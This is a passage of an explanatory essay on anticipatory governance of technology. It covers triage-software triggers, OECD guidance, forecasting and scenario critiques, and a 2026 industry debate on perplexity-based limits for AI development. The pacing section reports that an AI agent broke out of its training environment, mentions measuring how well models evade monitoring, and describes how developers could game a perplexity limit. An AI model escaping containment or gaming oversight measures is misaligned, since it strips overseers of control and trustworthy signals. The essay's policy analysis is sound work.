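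A single clinic can't run this check because it would have about 30 urgent calls in the quarter, and software no better than staff would have a nearly 30% chance of missing none of them. The unfair ratings in D are also hard to catch, since only some callers are old. The ministry learns of a missed case only when the patient turns up in hospital and somebody connects the two records, so it has to arrange for the records to be connected before the first clinic starts.

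Triggers detect only the changes that somebody anticipated, so the policy also needs a review date to look for others, including changes in what people value. The ministry should therefore consult patients like Ruth again as well as check the data. The review has to finish while the policy is still easy to reverse. If clinics sign three-year contracts, a review that finishes a month after they renew is too late.

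Finally, somebody must have the power to act. In 1925 the US Public Health Service had reasons to worry about leaded petrol and no law that let it stop shipments. A good plan names the official and also states what happens if that official does nothing:

| Trigger | Action | Who acts | If nobody acts within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or more missed urgent cases in a quarter | No new clinics join | Medical regulator | The freeze stays until the regulator lifts it |
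| One firm serves 60 per cent of clinics | Tender for a second supplier | Ministry's purchasing office | The firm may not sign up new clinics |
| Older callers get lower ratings for the same illness | Nurses take their calls | Medical regulator | The product's licence lapses |
| Thirty months after the first clinic starts | Full review, with patients | Minister | The whole scheme expires |

The last column matters most, because delay is the most common response to an awkward finding. The default should be whichever outcome is easier to undo.

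### The OECD framework

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) gives governments official guidance. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards for them. The framework has five elements, and how they apply depends on how far the technology has developed and what people are worried about.

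| Element | The OECD's advice | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Start from shared values, add those specific to the technology, and apply them from agenda-setting to regulation | The equal access criterion |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for weak signals, judge how ripe the technology is for intervention, then assess its possible futures | The indicators |
| Stakeholder engagement | Match the breadth and depth of engagement to the case, and stop vocal vested interests from dominating | Patients at the review |
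| Agile regulation | Repeat regulatory assessments, test products under supervision, and consider standards and codes of conduct | The triggers and the staged start |
| International co-operation | Agree on common analysis, evidence and standards | An accuracy test shared with other countries that buy the same software |

Values, intelligence and engagement cover much the same ground as Arizona's integration, foresight and engagement. Agile regulation is the useful addition, with no counterpart in Arizona's framework. But the key actions only call for "adaptive and iterative regulatory assessment cycles", without setting a threshold or a date. A general framework could hardly set these, so each ministry has to set its own.

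The OECD has since produced more specific material. In *Strategic intelligence tools for emerging technology governance*, Robinson and Doherty (2025) argue for better foresight and adaptable regulation, and warn that badly governed technologies could damage public trust and democracy. The OECD's web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* lists horizon scanning, technology assessment, foresight and analysis of large data sets as forms of strategic intelligence. The organisation has also built a neurotechnology toolkit with 13 goals, organised around the five elements, and worked with the World Health Organization on a tool for assessing health technologies.

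The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) offers some evidence of what governments do with the framework, comparing national strategies, regulations and advisory bodies on the five elements. It finds a shift towards more forward-looking regulation but concludes that "implementation remains uneven across jurisdictions". However, the OECD is judging its members and partners by its own framework, and a national strategy can mention every element without changing any decision about a laboratory.

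### Watching AI in nuclear power

In many fields, nobody collects the necessary indicators. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, argue that this is true of AI in nuclear energy. Researchers use AI to design reactor cores and plan maintenance, and some are working on reactors that would run with few or no human operators. Ontario Power Generation has developed an assistant, ChatOPG, with Microsoft. Students and engineers also use general-purpose AI to analyse data and write reports, and hardly anyone records this use.

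Small decisions of this kind can matter decades later. The seawall height and emergency generator location at Fukushima Daiichi, both settled before construction began, made the accident worse. Verma and Williams fear that AI could introduce new ways for a plant to fail, create security gaps and leave staff without skills they need in an emergency. They point out that earlier anticipatory projects, such as those on self-driving cars and solar geoengineering, engaged the public only once and never built the rest of the system.

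Verma and Williams's observatory would begin with an annual international survey of researchers, plant staff, regulators and students, followed by interviews in the United States and Australia. A public website, modeled on an existing observatory for gene editing, would publish the results and track new regulation. Workshops would bring together AI specialists, nuclear specialists and members of the public to discuss benefits and harms, and later to agree on norms. Firms with commercial secrets could describe their uses of AI in broad terms, and Verma and Williams are considering a confidential review board that would publish only trends.

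The proposal is useful because a regulator can't set a trigger on something nobody measures. Its weakness is that it has no power over firms or regulators. Firms could ignore the survey, and the uses they most want to hide may be the ones a regulator most needs to see. Verma and Williams also want the nuclear industry to declare its use of AI in every part of its work, which would help, but only a regulator could compel that. Regulators wouldn't have to respond to the survey's results either. The observatory would be much more useful if nuclear regulators agreed beforehand to respond in writing to certain findings, such as a report that plants had replaced a human check with an AI one.

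### When nobody can estimate the odds

Triggers work for dangers described well enough to measure. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) summarises a guide for dangers that are hard to describe that well. Three researchers developed the guide with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

For many AI risks, estimates of likelihood and severity are unreliable because there is little history, the systems change quickly, and the way a system behaves in tests doesn't always predict how it behaves in use. People may know that AI can help with certain steps of a cyberattack without knowing how many more attacks an economy will suffer. Policymakers then face an "evidence dilemma", a form of Collingridge's dilemma in which they can either act on poor information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late. Meanwhile, the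 share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025.

The guide advises governments to focus less on predicting harm and more on reducing vulnerability, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the ability to adapt. People in earthquake zones, for example, have long reinforced buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will happen.

In the triage case, clinics could have staff sort the calls by hand one day a month, so that they still know how to do it during a two-day failure like the one in B. A limit on how many clinics one product may serve would contain a hidden fault like the one in D. Short contracts, and records that a clinic can take with it, would make it easier to leave a bad supplier. None of these measures depends on knowing which scenario will come true.

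*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* supports this by arguing that governments can define what they must be able to do in a crisis across many possible futures, but cannot accurately rank the risks. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and risks judged extremely unlikely, so it can miss a new danger because nobody can estimate it.

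The advice has limits. The monthly practice day costs money every year, whether or not the software ever fails. A government has many vulnerabilities, and it needs some view of which harms are likelier to decide which to reduce first and how much to spend. Keeping room to adapt helps little where the harm would be permanent. The approach suits the many cases where a harm would be serious but a prepared society could recover from it.

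### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026, people at two leading AI companies argued publicly about how to pace AI development. They proposed what was in effect a trigger, though they weren't discussing anticipatory governance, and most of the ways a trigger can go wrong came up in the argument.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on common limits. They would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements.

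Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word of an N-word text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model. The exponent is the "loss", which developers track during pretraining, when they train a model on huge amounts of text.

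Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

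Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

One is that loss misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. Combining Kaplan's figures with those in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives this comparison of four older OpenAI models:

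| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reference point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit set just below o3's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a line predicting capability scores from perplexity and release date for 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the pace, though the share of the usual pace that remained could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Ivanov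 doubts that the figure would apply exactly to the leading companies' models, and those companies would probably put more effort into whatever the cap did not restrict.

Kaplan's next objection is that companies could raise a model's perplexity without making it weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, since it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly. Suppose it trains a model with a perplexity of 8 to give a probability of one in a million to one word in every hundred that the model would otherwise have predicted about as well as the rest. The model's perplexity would rise to 9, making it look like an earlier,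 weaker model.

Larsen and his colleagues think competent auditors could catch crude versions by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring back hidden abilities. Some cases would be unclear even to an auditor, because a company may have honest reasons to change how it divides text into words, or to train a model on something other than predicting the next word.

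Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies further into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or everyone agreed to relax it.

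They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development for a while and create a standard that others could improve. Their reasoning seems right for triggers generally, since a flawed threshold that someone independent checks is a better start than an ideal one that nobody checks.

Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the research speedup, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Several indicators are harder to game than one, because a trick that distorts one may not affect the others.

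Better indicators would not solve the enforcement problem. Constantin reports that an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. In September the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says set it back against its competitors. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so its next promise to stop is less believable. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with wide access to its systems, which would make broken promises easier to detect, but a company that invites evaluators in can also end their access. Enforcing the limit on a company that had decided to cross it would require a body with legal powers or a contract with real penalties.

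### How quickly an indicator wears out

Kaplan's suggestion of measuring finished models has its own difficulty, as ARC-AGI-3 illustrates. In this test, an AI system has to figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every puzzle and that the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models (results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

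A regulator who reviewed the score every March would have seen almost no progress at the first review and a score near the test's maximum at the next. An annual survey, such as the one Verma and Williams propose, could miss such a change entirely. For fast-moving technologies, it is better to measure at each major release than on a fixed schedule, and officials should choose the next test well before scores reach the maximum on the current one.

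The two November scores also show how much a trigger depends on the details of its definition. The same model would have crossed an 80 per cent threshold on one set-up and not on the other, so the rule has to name the set-up. Where the worry is misuse or loss of control, the higher score is usually the one to use, because people who want to get the most out of a system will also adapt their tools to it.

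### A date written into law

Writing a promise into law can make it enforceable, but lawmakers can still postpone the date it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for triaging emergency patients. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

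The European Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, would have started the duties a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary standards and guidance were ready, and no later than those two dates. Legislators kept the dates and dropped this trigger. A fixed date lets firms plan, and it avoids letting the Commission, which shares responsibility for the standards, decide when they are ready. It also means the duties will start on time even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them once more.

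The argument for waiting was fair, since firms struggle to comply with requirements that nobody has yet spelled out. But patients and job applicants go without the protection for up to sixteen months longer, and firms that prepared early have learned that waiting would have been cheaper. A government that sets a start date should therefore treat preparation as an indicator, and check a year ahead whether the standards, inspectors and budgets are on schedule, while there is still time to speed them up.

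The triage ministry can't stop a future parliament from moving its review date, but it can discourage postponement by writing a fallback into the licence. If the review is delayed, no new clinics can join, firms must report every missed urgent case they learn of, and the minister has to explain the delay to parliament in person.

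## What is lost when futures are treated as possible and not predicted

Some critics say that calling a future possible assumes too much knowledge, because nobody can know even what might happen in a world that new technology has transformed. Others object that it tells officials too little, because without a probability they can't tell how much weight to give a scenario. Both criticisms could apply to the triage ministry.

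### Imagined futures and the present

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that anticipatory governance claims too much. He agrees that societies should prepare for trouble but denies that they need even tentative knowledge of the future to do so. Firefighters train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power plant, and driving instructors teach learners to expect a child to follow a ball into the street. Both are preparing for accidents in the world as it is, and they know these can happen because similar ones already have.

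He accepts extrapolation from present trends, such as rising sea levels, but objects to describing a society that some future technology has transformed, because the people in it will have changed too. For example, asking how mind-reading machines would affect privacy requires guessing how society will develop before anyone has built one.

Nordmann thinks that trying to anticipate the future does harm. Imagined futures start to seem real, so an ethicist begins with "if machines could read minds" and ends by demanding new privacy laws at once. They also distract people, as when technology assessors expected new science to decide where energy would come from and missed the spread of fracking, an old idea. Judging future technologies by today's values is paternalistic towards the people who will live with them. Planners also come to believe that they can control history. Nordmann sees the search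 for a solution to Collingridge's dilemma as part of this illusion, so he would distrust any advice about the right moment to intervene.

Urueña, who studies responsible innovation, replied in 2021 that these charges apply to some uses of imagined futures much more than to others.

| Use of an imagined future | What people do with it | How far the charges apply |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Treat it as a forecast and act on it | Fully |
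| Strategic | Fix a target and plan a route to it | Partly; the target can come to seem settled, and people may notice only what bears on it |
| Exploratory | Compare several futures in order to learn | Less; the variety shows that no future is fixed, if the group also studies the present |
| Critical | Ask who is promoting a vision, what it assumes and whom it serves | Hardly at all; the vision already exists |

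Practitioners of anticipatory governance reject the predictive use of scenarios, so on this view Nordmann mostly criticises something they do not do. He recommends the critical use himself, and he accepts scenarios that people judge as proposals without supposing that they may come about. His criticism therefore leaves much of the method intact. When Ruth rejected scenario D, she was judging an arrangement and didn't need to believe it was coming. A facilitator who asks "Would you want this?" can learn what she values without implying anything about the future.

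The reply is weaker in practice. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), Urueña's own review of 17 published exercises, found that most explored a technology's possible effects and went no further. Only five openly questioned its purposes, and two of these mainly asked how to promote the technology without causing problems. The four American gene-editing scenarios had a similar gap, since editing went ahead somewhere in each.

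Preparation sometimes requires knowledge of the future. Nordmann lists quantum computers among the things that exist only as hopes, and he advises against anticipating a world that contains them. But spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists, so officials who wait until then to replace today's encryption will be too late. They need to know what such a computer could do, but not what society will be like around it. Nordmann's advice works only where people can still prepare after the first warning.

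### Why a detailed story feels likely

Without probabilities, attention and money tend to go to the most vivid story, and vivid stories predictably mislead people. Adding an event can make a story seem more likely but can never make it so, because the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one alone.

The probability of a scenario falls quickly as events are added to it. In Scenario B, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the hospitals sign an exclusive deal, an 80 per cent chance that rivals then leave, a 60 per cent chance that the firm then doubles its price, and a 50 per cent chance that its service later fails for two days. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the chance that all four happen is about 17 per cent.

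People often judge an outcome together with a possible cause to be more likely than the outcome alone, although it cannot be. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students and 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of an outcome alone, and others estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

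| Who judged | Outcome | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% (a Californian earthquake causes it) |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% (the Soviet Union also invades Poland) |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices also rise dramatically) |

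One group of forecasters gave an invasion and a diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that another group gave the break alone. The two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, though, so no individual contradicted himself.

When asked which was more probable, 58 per cent of students chose a man having had a heart attack and being over 55 over his simply having had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made this mistake when the age belonged to a different man, so the causal link between age and heart attacks seems to explain much of the error. This is a problem for scenario writers, because they make a scenario plausible by explaining why each event leads to the next, and those explanations probably also make the scenario feel more likely than it is.

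The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) disputes that such answers show faulty reasoning, arguing that many of the errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. His criticism suggests asking instead how many of 100 similar countries would see an outcome.

Treating futures as possible without estimating how likely they are can distort a budget. Suppose a national failure of the triage software would cost €100 million, and a slow rise in wrongly refused appointments would cost €10 million. Workshop participants who hear both scenarios will probably want to spend the money on preventing the failure. But if the failure has a 1 per cent chance and the slow rise a 30 per cent chance, the expected losses are €1 million and €3 million, so the slow rise deserves more attention.

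Scenarios also leave out the many small ways a plan can fail. If a rollout depends on ten independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing, though no single failure is likely enough to make a convincing scenario.

Tversky and Kahneman grant that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability. A ministry can avoid this by having a separate group estimate the probability of each outcome without reading the scenarios.

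### The probabilities nobody states

Organisers who refuse to discuss likelihood still make judgements about it. When they treat a driver as "certain" and write it into every story, they in effect give it a probability near 100 per cent. They also judge likelihood when they drop a corner of the scenario grid because it seems far-fetched, or when writers remove a step that test readers call implausible.

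In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) record a judgement of likelihood that most teams would make without recording it. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they built a grid for 2025 from tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the American AI industry. They wrote scenarios for three corners and left out the fourth, in which tensions fell and the industry declined, because they and the experts they consulted thought it unlikely.

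A judgement about which scenarios are plausible can decide the policy. In the triage table, the open licence has a largest regret of 50, compared with 15 for the staged licence, but the 50 comes entirely from scenario D. If someone excludes D as implausible, the two licences tie at 15, and that person has influenced the choice more than anyone who scored the licences.

If the minister picks the staged licence, she either thinks scenario A is less than about 59 per cent likely or is accepting a lower expected score as insurance.

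Hopster's test, which asks for a mechanism or a precedent, reduces the problem by replacing a vague feeling about likelihood with something people can check, but somebody still has to decide how strong the mechanism must be. The best remedy is to make that judgement visible. Before the team strikes out a scenario, each member can write down a rough probability range and a reason, and the team can publish the ranges without averaging them. If one member says 1 to 5 per cent and another 20 to 40, the scenario should stay until they have explained the difference.

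### The pull of the present

People judge plausibility from what they already know, so the developments that matter most may strike them as silly. Scenario planning began partly as an answer to this problem. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts how Herman Kahn turned to scenarios at RAND as a substitute for experience, because nuclear war had no precedent. But people still rely on their present assumptions when they write scenarios and check them for plausibility.

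In 2022 a tournament asked 169 people about future threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as early as it did, in July 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 per cent. A scenario team that dropped everything below 5 per cent would have kept this development if it had used the experts' estimate, but not if it had used the superforecasters'.

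These were forecasts, so the objection applies to forecasting as much as to scenarios. Nobody has a reliable method for anticipating surprises. The objection also conflicts with the previous advice, because a panel that removes unlikely stories to protect itself from vivid ones will also remove some surprises.

A team can handle the conflict by discussing such stories but leaving them out of the budget calculation. It can reserve one extra scenario for something its members think just short of plausible, and ask only whether the policy would leave any way to respond. It can also rely on measures that work whatever happens, such as the clinics' monthly day of sorting calls by hand. Nordmann recommends this kind of preparation, which is most useful for events that no one on the team foresaw.

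### No result to learn from

Forecasters find out whether they were right, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, while someone who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many questions, the scores show whose forecasts deserve attention, and forecasters can see whether they are usually too confident.

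A team could write poor scenarios for twenty years without learning that they were poor, because later events don't clearly test them. If the future resembles one of the team's four scenarios, the writers can take credit, and if it resembles none of them, they can say they never meant to predict it.

A prediction can have a clear result that shows whether it was right, as in a bet described in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet over whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He had conceded by August 2026. If he had instead written a scenario in which AI remained a modest assistant, nothing would have obliged him to change his mind.

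The objection is correct even though scenarios have a purpose other than prediction. A set of scenarios may lead a ministry to close a gap in the law, but the ministry still can't tell whether the team that wrote them will do well next time. The team can partly fix this by attaching questions with definite answers to each scenario.

### What forecasters can see

If the alternative to scenarios is forecasting, its record matters. That record is good over short periods, and weakens or disappears further out.

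| How far ahead | What people forecast | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a year | Political events with a definite answer | The best forecasters beat intelligence analysts who had classified information |
| About three years | AI, climate technology, weapons | Individuals did no better than simply extending the trend |
| Three to five years | Political events | Accuracy fell towards that of random guessing |
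| Decades | Human-level AI, human extinction | Nobody can check yet |

The short-term result comes from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that Tetlock's group beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 or 30 per cent, which appears to mean that its Brier score was lower by that amount. Teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Subject knowledge alone does not make someone a good forecaster. In Tetlock's earlier research, events that political experts had called 100 per cent certain happened only 80 per cent of the time.

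The 2022 tournament extends the test to about three years. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours the formulas. Even so, an official with no budget for forecasters can start by extending the existing trend.

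The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy over three years and their views on long-term risks, so short-term accuracy gave almost no guidance on whose views of the far future to trust. Estimates of distant events are also unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the median date at which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart, and that framing a question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

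### How forecasts of AI turned out

AI is a hard test, because it has moved faster than most subjects that forecasters study.

| Forecast | When people made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The scores AI went on to reach on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading: 7 to 20 per cent likely (superforecasters), 21 to 44 per cent (experts) | 2022 | AI reached them by mid-2025 |
| The longest software task AI can finish with 80 per cent success, by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
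| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040: 60 per cent (experts) | 2025 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The software forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and by the time it closed, AI had already made most of the progress expected for the year.

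The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the 60 per cent figure in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It was not wrong, since "by 2040" includes 2026, but spread evenly over fifteen years it would imply a chance of about 4 per cent in any one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

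Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who follow the subject closely made these forecasts one year ahead, an easier task than the three-year forecasts of 2022, which may explain the better result.

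Officials cannot correct for forecasting errors by assuming that every technology will arrive early. The people who underestimated AI in 2022 overestimated climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

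### Forecast questions as signposts

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using scenarios and forecasting for what each does well. Scenario writers describe several distant futures, and forecasters then estimate the answers to groups of short-term questions that would have different answers in each future. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

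One example starts from four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". One signpost for the triumphant scenario was whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. It grew by roughly 5 per cent, which counted against that scenario. One result proves little, but a whole group of forecasts moving in the same direction would justify a change of strategy. Officials also get an earlier warning from forecasts than from ordinary indicators, because a forecast can change before the event happens.

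Suppose the ministry in the triage case first gives each scenario a 25 per cent chance. It judges that, in scenario D, the first audit would have an 80 per cent chance of finding that the software rates older patients as less urgent than younger ones with the same illness. It puts that chance at 10 per cent in each of the other scenarios. The finding would raise the probability of D from 25 to 73 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 7 per cent. If forecasters put the chance of the finding at 60 per cent, the probability of D is already about 46 per cent before any audit takes place.

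A yes would also reopen the policy decision, because with D at a probability of 73 per cent and the other three sharing the rest equally, the ban has an expected score of 52 at equal weights and the staged licence 50.

It is hard to find questions whose answers would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method for finding them, using the dispute over whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters, collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views, and estimated how informative each answer would be. A ministry could do the same on a small scale by asking each panel member what news next year would change her mind.

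CSET tried a version of the combined method in 2020 with about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students. Page and colleagues broke their three scenarios into trends, such as rising tension between the United States and China, and chose measurements for each trend. They scored each measurement by dividing the difference between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data by the width of the projection's margin of error. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The margin was $156 billion wide, so the measurement scored 0.9. Four measurements of tension averaged 0.6, which was evidence against the one scenario in which tension fell.

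Tension rose and the AI industry boomed, which matches one of the two scenarios the crowd's answers favoured. But the crowd was badly wrong about trade, which was roughly $655 billion in 2021 according to American customs figures, close to the projection from past data. A signpost can therefore favour the right scenario for the wrong reason, so a group needs several unrelated questions. In an early check of 16 questions with known answers, CSET found signs that crowds could spot departures from a trend, but 16 questions are too few to be sure.

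Putting a probability on a whole scenario is riskier than putting one on a short question with a definite answer. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, with no option for "none of these". Respondents estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario came closest to what had happened. The report first presented the 23 per cent average for rapid progress as the probability of that scenario, and Murphy and colleagues corrected the wording after outside critics objected.

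Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts help officials most when they are conditional. A minister who knows that a bad event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether her policy would change that chance. She would learn more from two forecasts of missed urgent cases, one assuming the staged licence and one assuming the ban.

Combining the methods has its own limits. The signposts can point only to scenarios that somebody has already written, although a series of answers that fits none of them is a useful warning. Forecasters who want a particular policy may skew their answers, as Page and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has yet shown that governments make better decisions by combining the two methods than by using either alone.

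### Which decisions can do without probabilities

Despite these objections, scenarios are still useful for learning what people value and finding gaps in the law. Ruth's conditions would be worth knowing even if scenario D had no chance of happening, and a regulator without the power to stop a faulty product has that problem whichever future occurs.

The objection about vivid stories holds for one common use of scenarios, dividing a fixed budget among several dangers. That task needs at least rough odds, and a ministry that refuses to state them will be guided by whichever story people remember. Because scenarios can't be scored, they are also unsuitable for short-term yearly decisions, such as how many inspectors to hire. A trend line or a group of forecasters will usually do better there, and the ministry will find out when they are wrong. Nordmann is right about technologies so new that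 nobody can describe a first use, where it is better to examine the promises people are making now.

For a single decision with consequences decades away, forecasting has no record that would justify trusting it over scenarios. People who use scenarios often assume probabilities without stating them, and present concerns shape the futures they imagine. For such decisions, these weaknesses limit the approach but are not reasons to reject it, because forecasters are also influenced by the present, and unstated probabilities do less harm once people write them down. A realistic chance of permanent harm can justify precautions even when estimates of its probability are low and disputed.

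Licensing the triage software falls between these cases. The ministry can use its four scenarios to write the licence and list the powers it needs, then pay forecasters to answer a dozen signpost questions about the next twelve months. If it also records what its own panel expects, it can compare the panel's accuracy with the forecasters' at the first review and decide whose judgement to rely on for the second.

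## Judging whether an exercise did its work

A reviewer can't judge scenarios right or wrong by what later happens, and so has to look at how the organisers ran the exercise and what officials did with it. Such reviews are rare. One reason, according to *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008), is that many organisers regard holding the event as a success in itself.

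Rowe and colleagues started from nine criteria that Rowe and Frewer had drawn from earlier research. Participants should broadly represent the people affected, join early, work under independent organisers, see how decisions are reached and have a real influence on policy. They also need a clear task, enough time and information, and a structured way of reaching decisions. Rowe and colleagues left out the ninth, that the exercise should be worth its cost, because they found it hard to assess. An exercise could meet all nine and still ask people only how to introduce a technology that others had already chosen. The five questions below cover most of these criteria and include whether people could refuse the technology.

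| Question | Where to find the evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topic and the wording? | Dated terms of reference, minutes, early drafts | The sponsor settled both alone, or wrote the goals after the work had started |
| Who took part, and who did not? | Attendance records set against a census and an independent survey | Officials or campaigners quote the volunteers' views as the public's |
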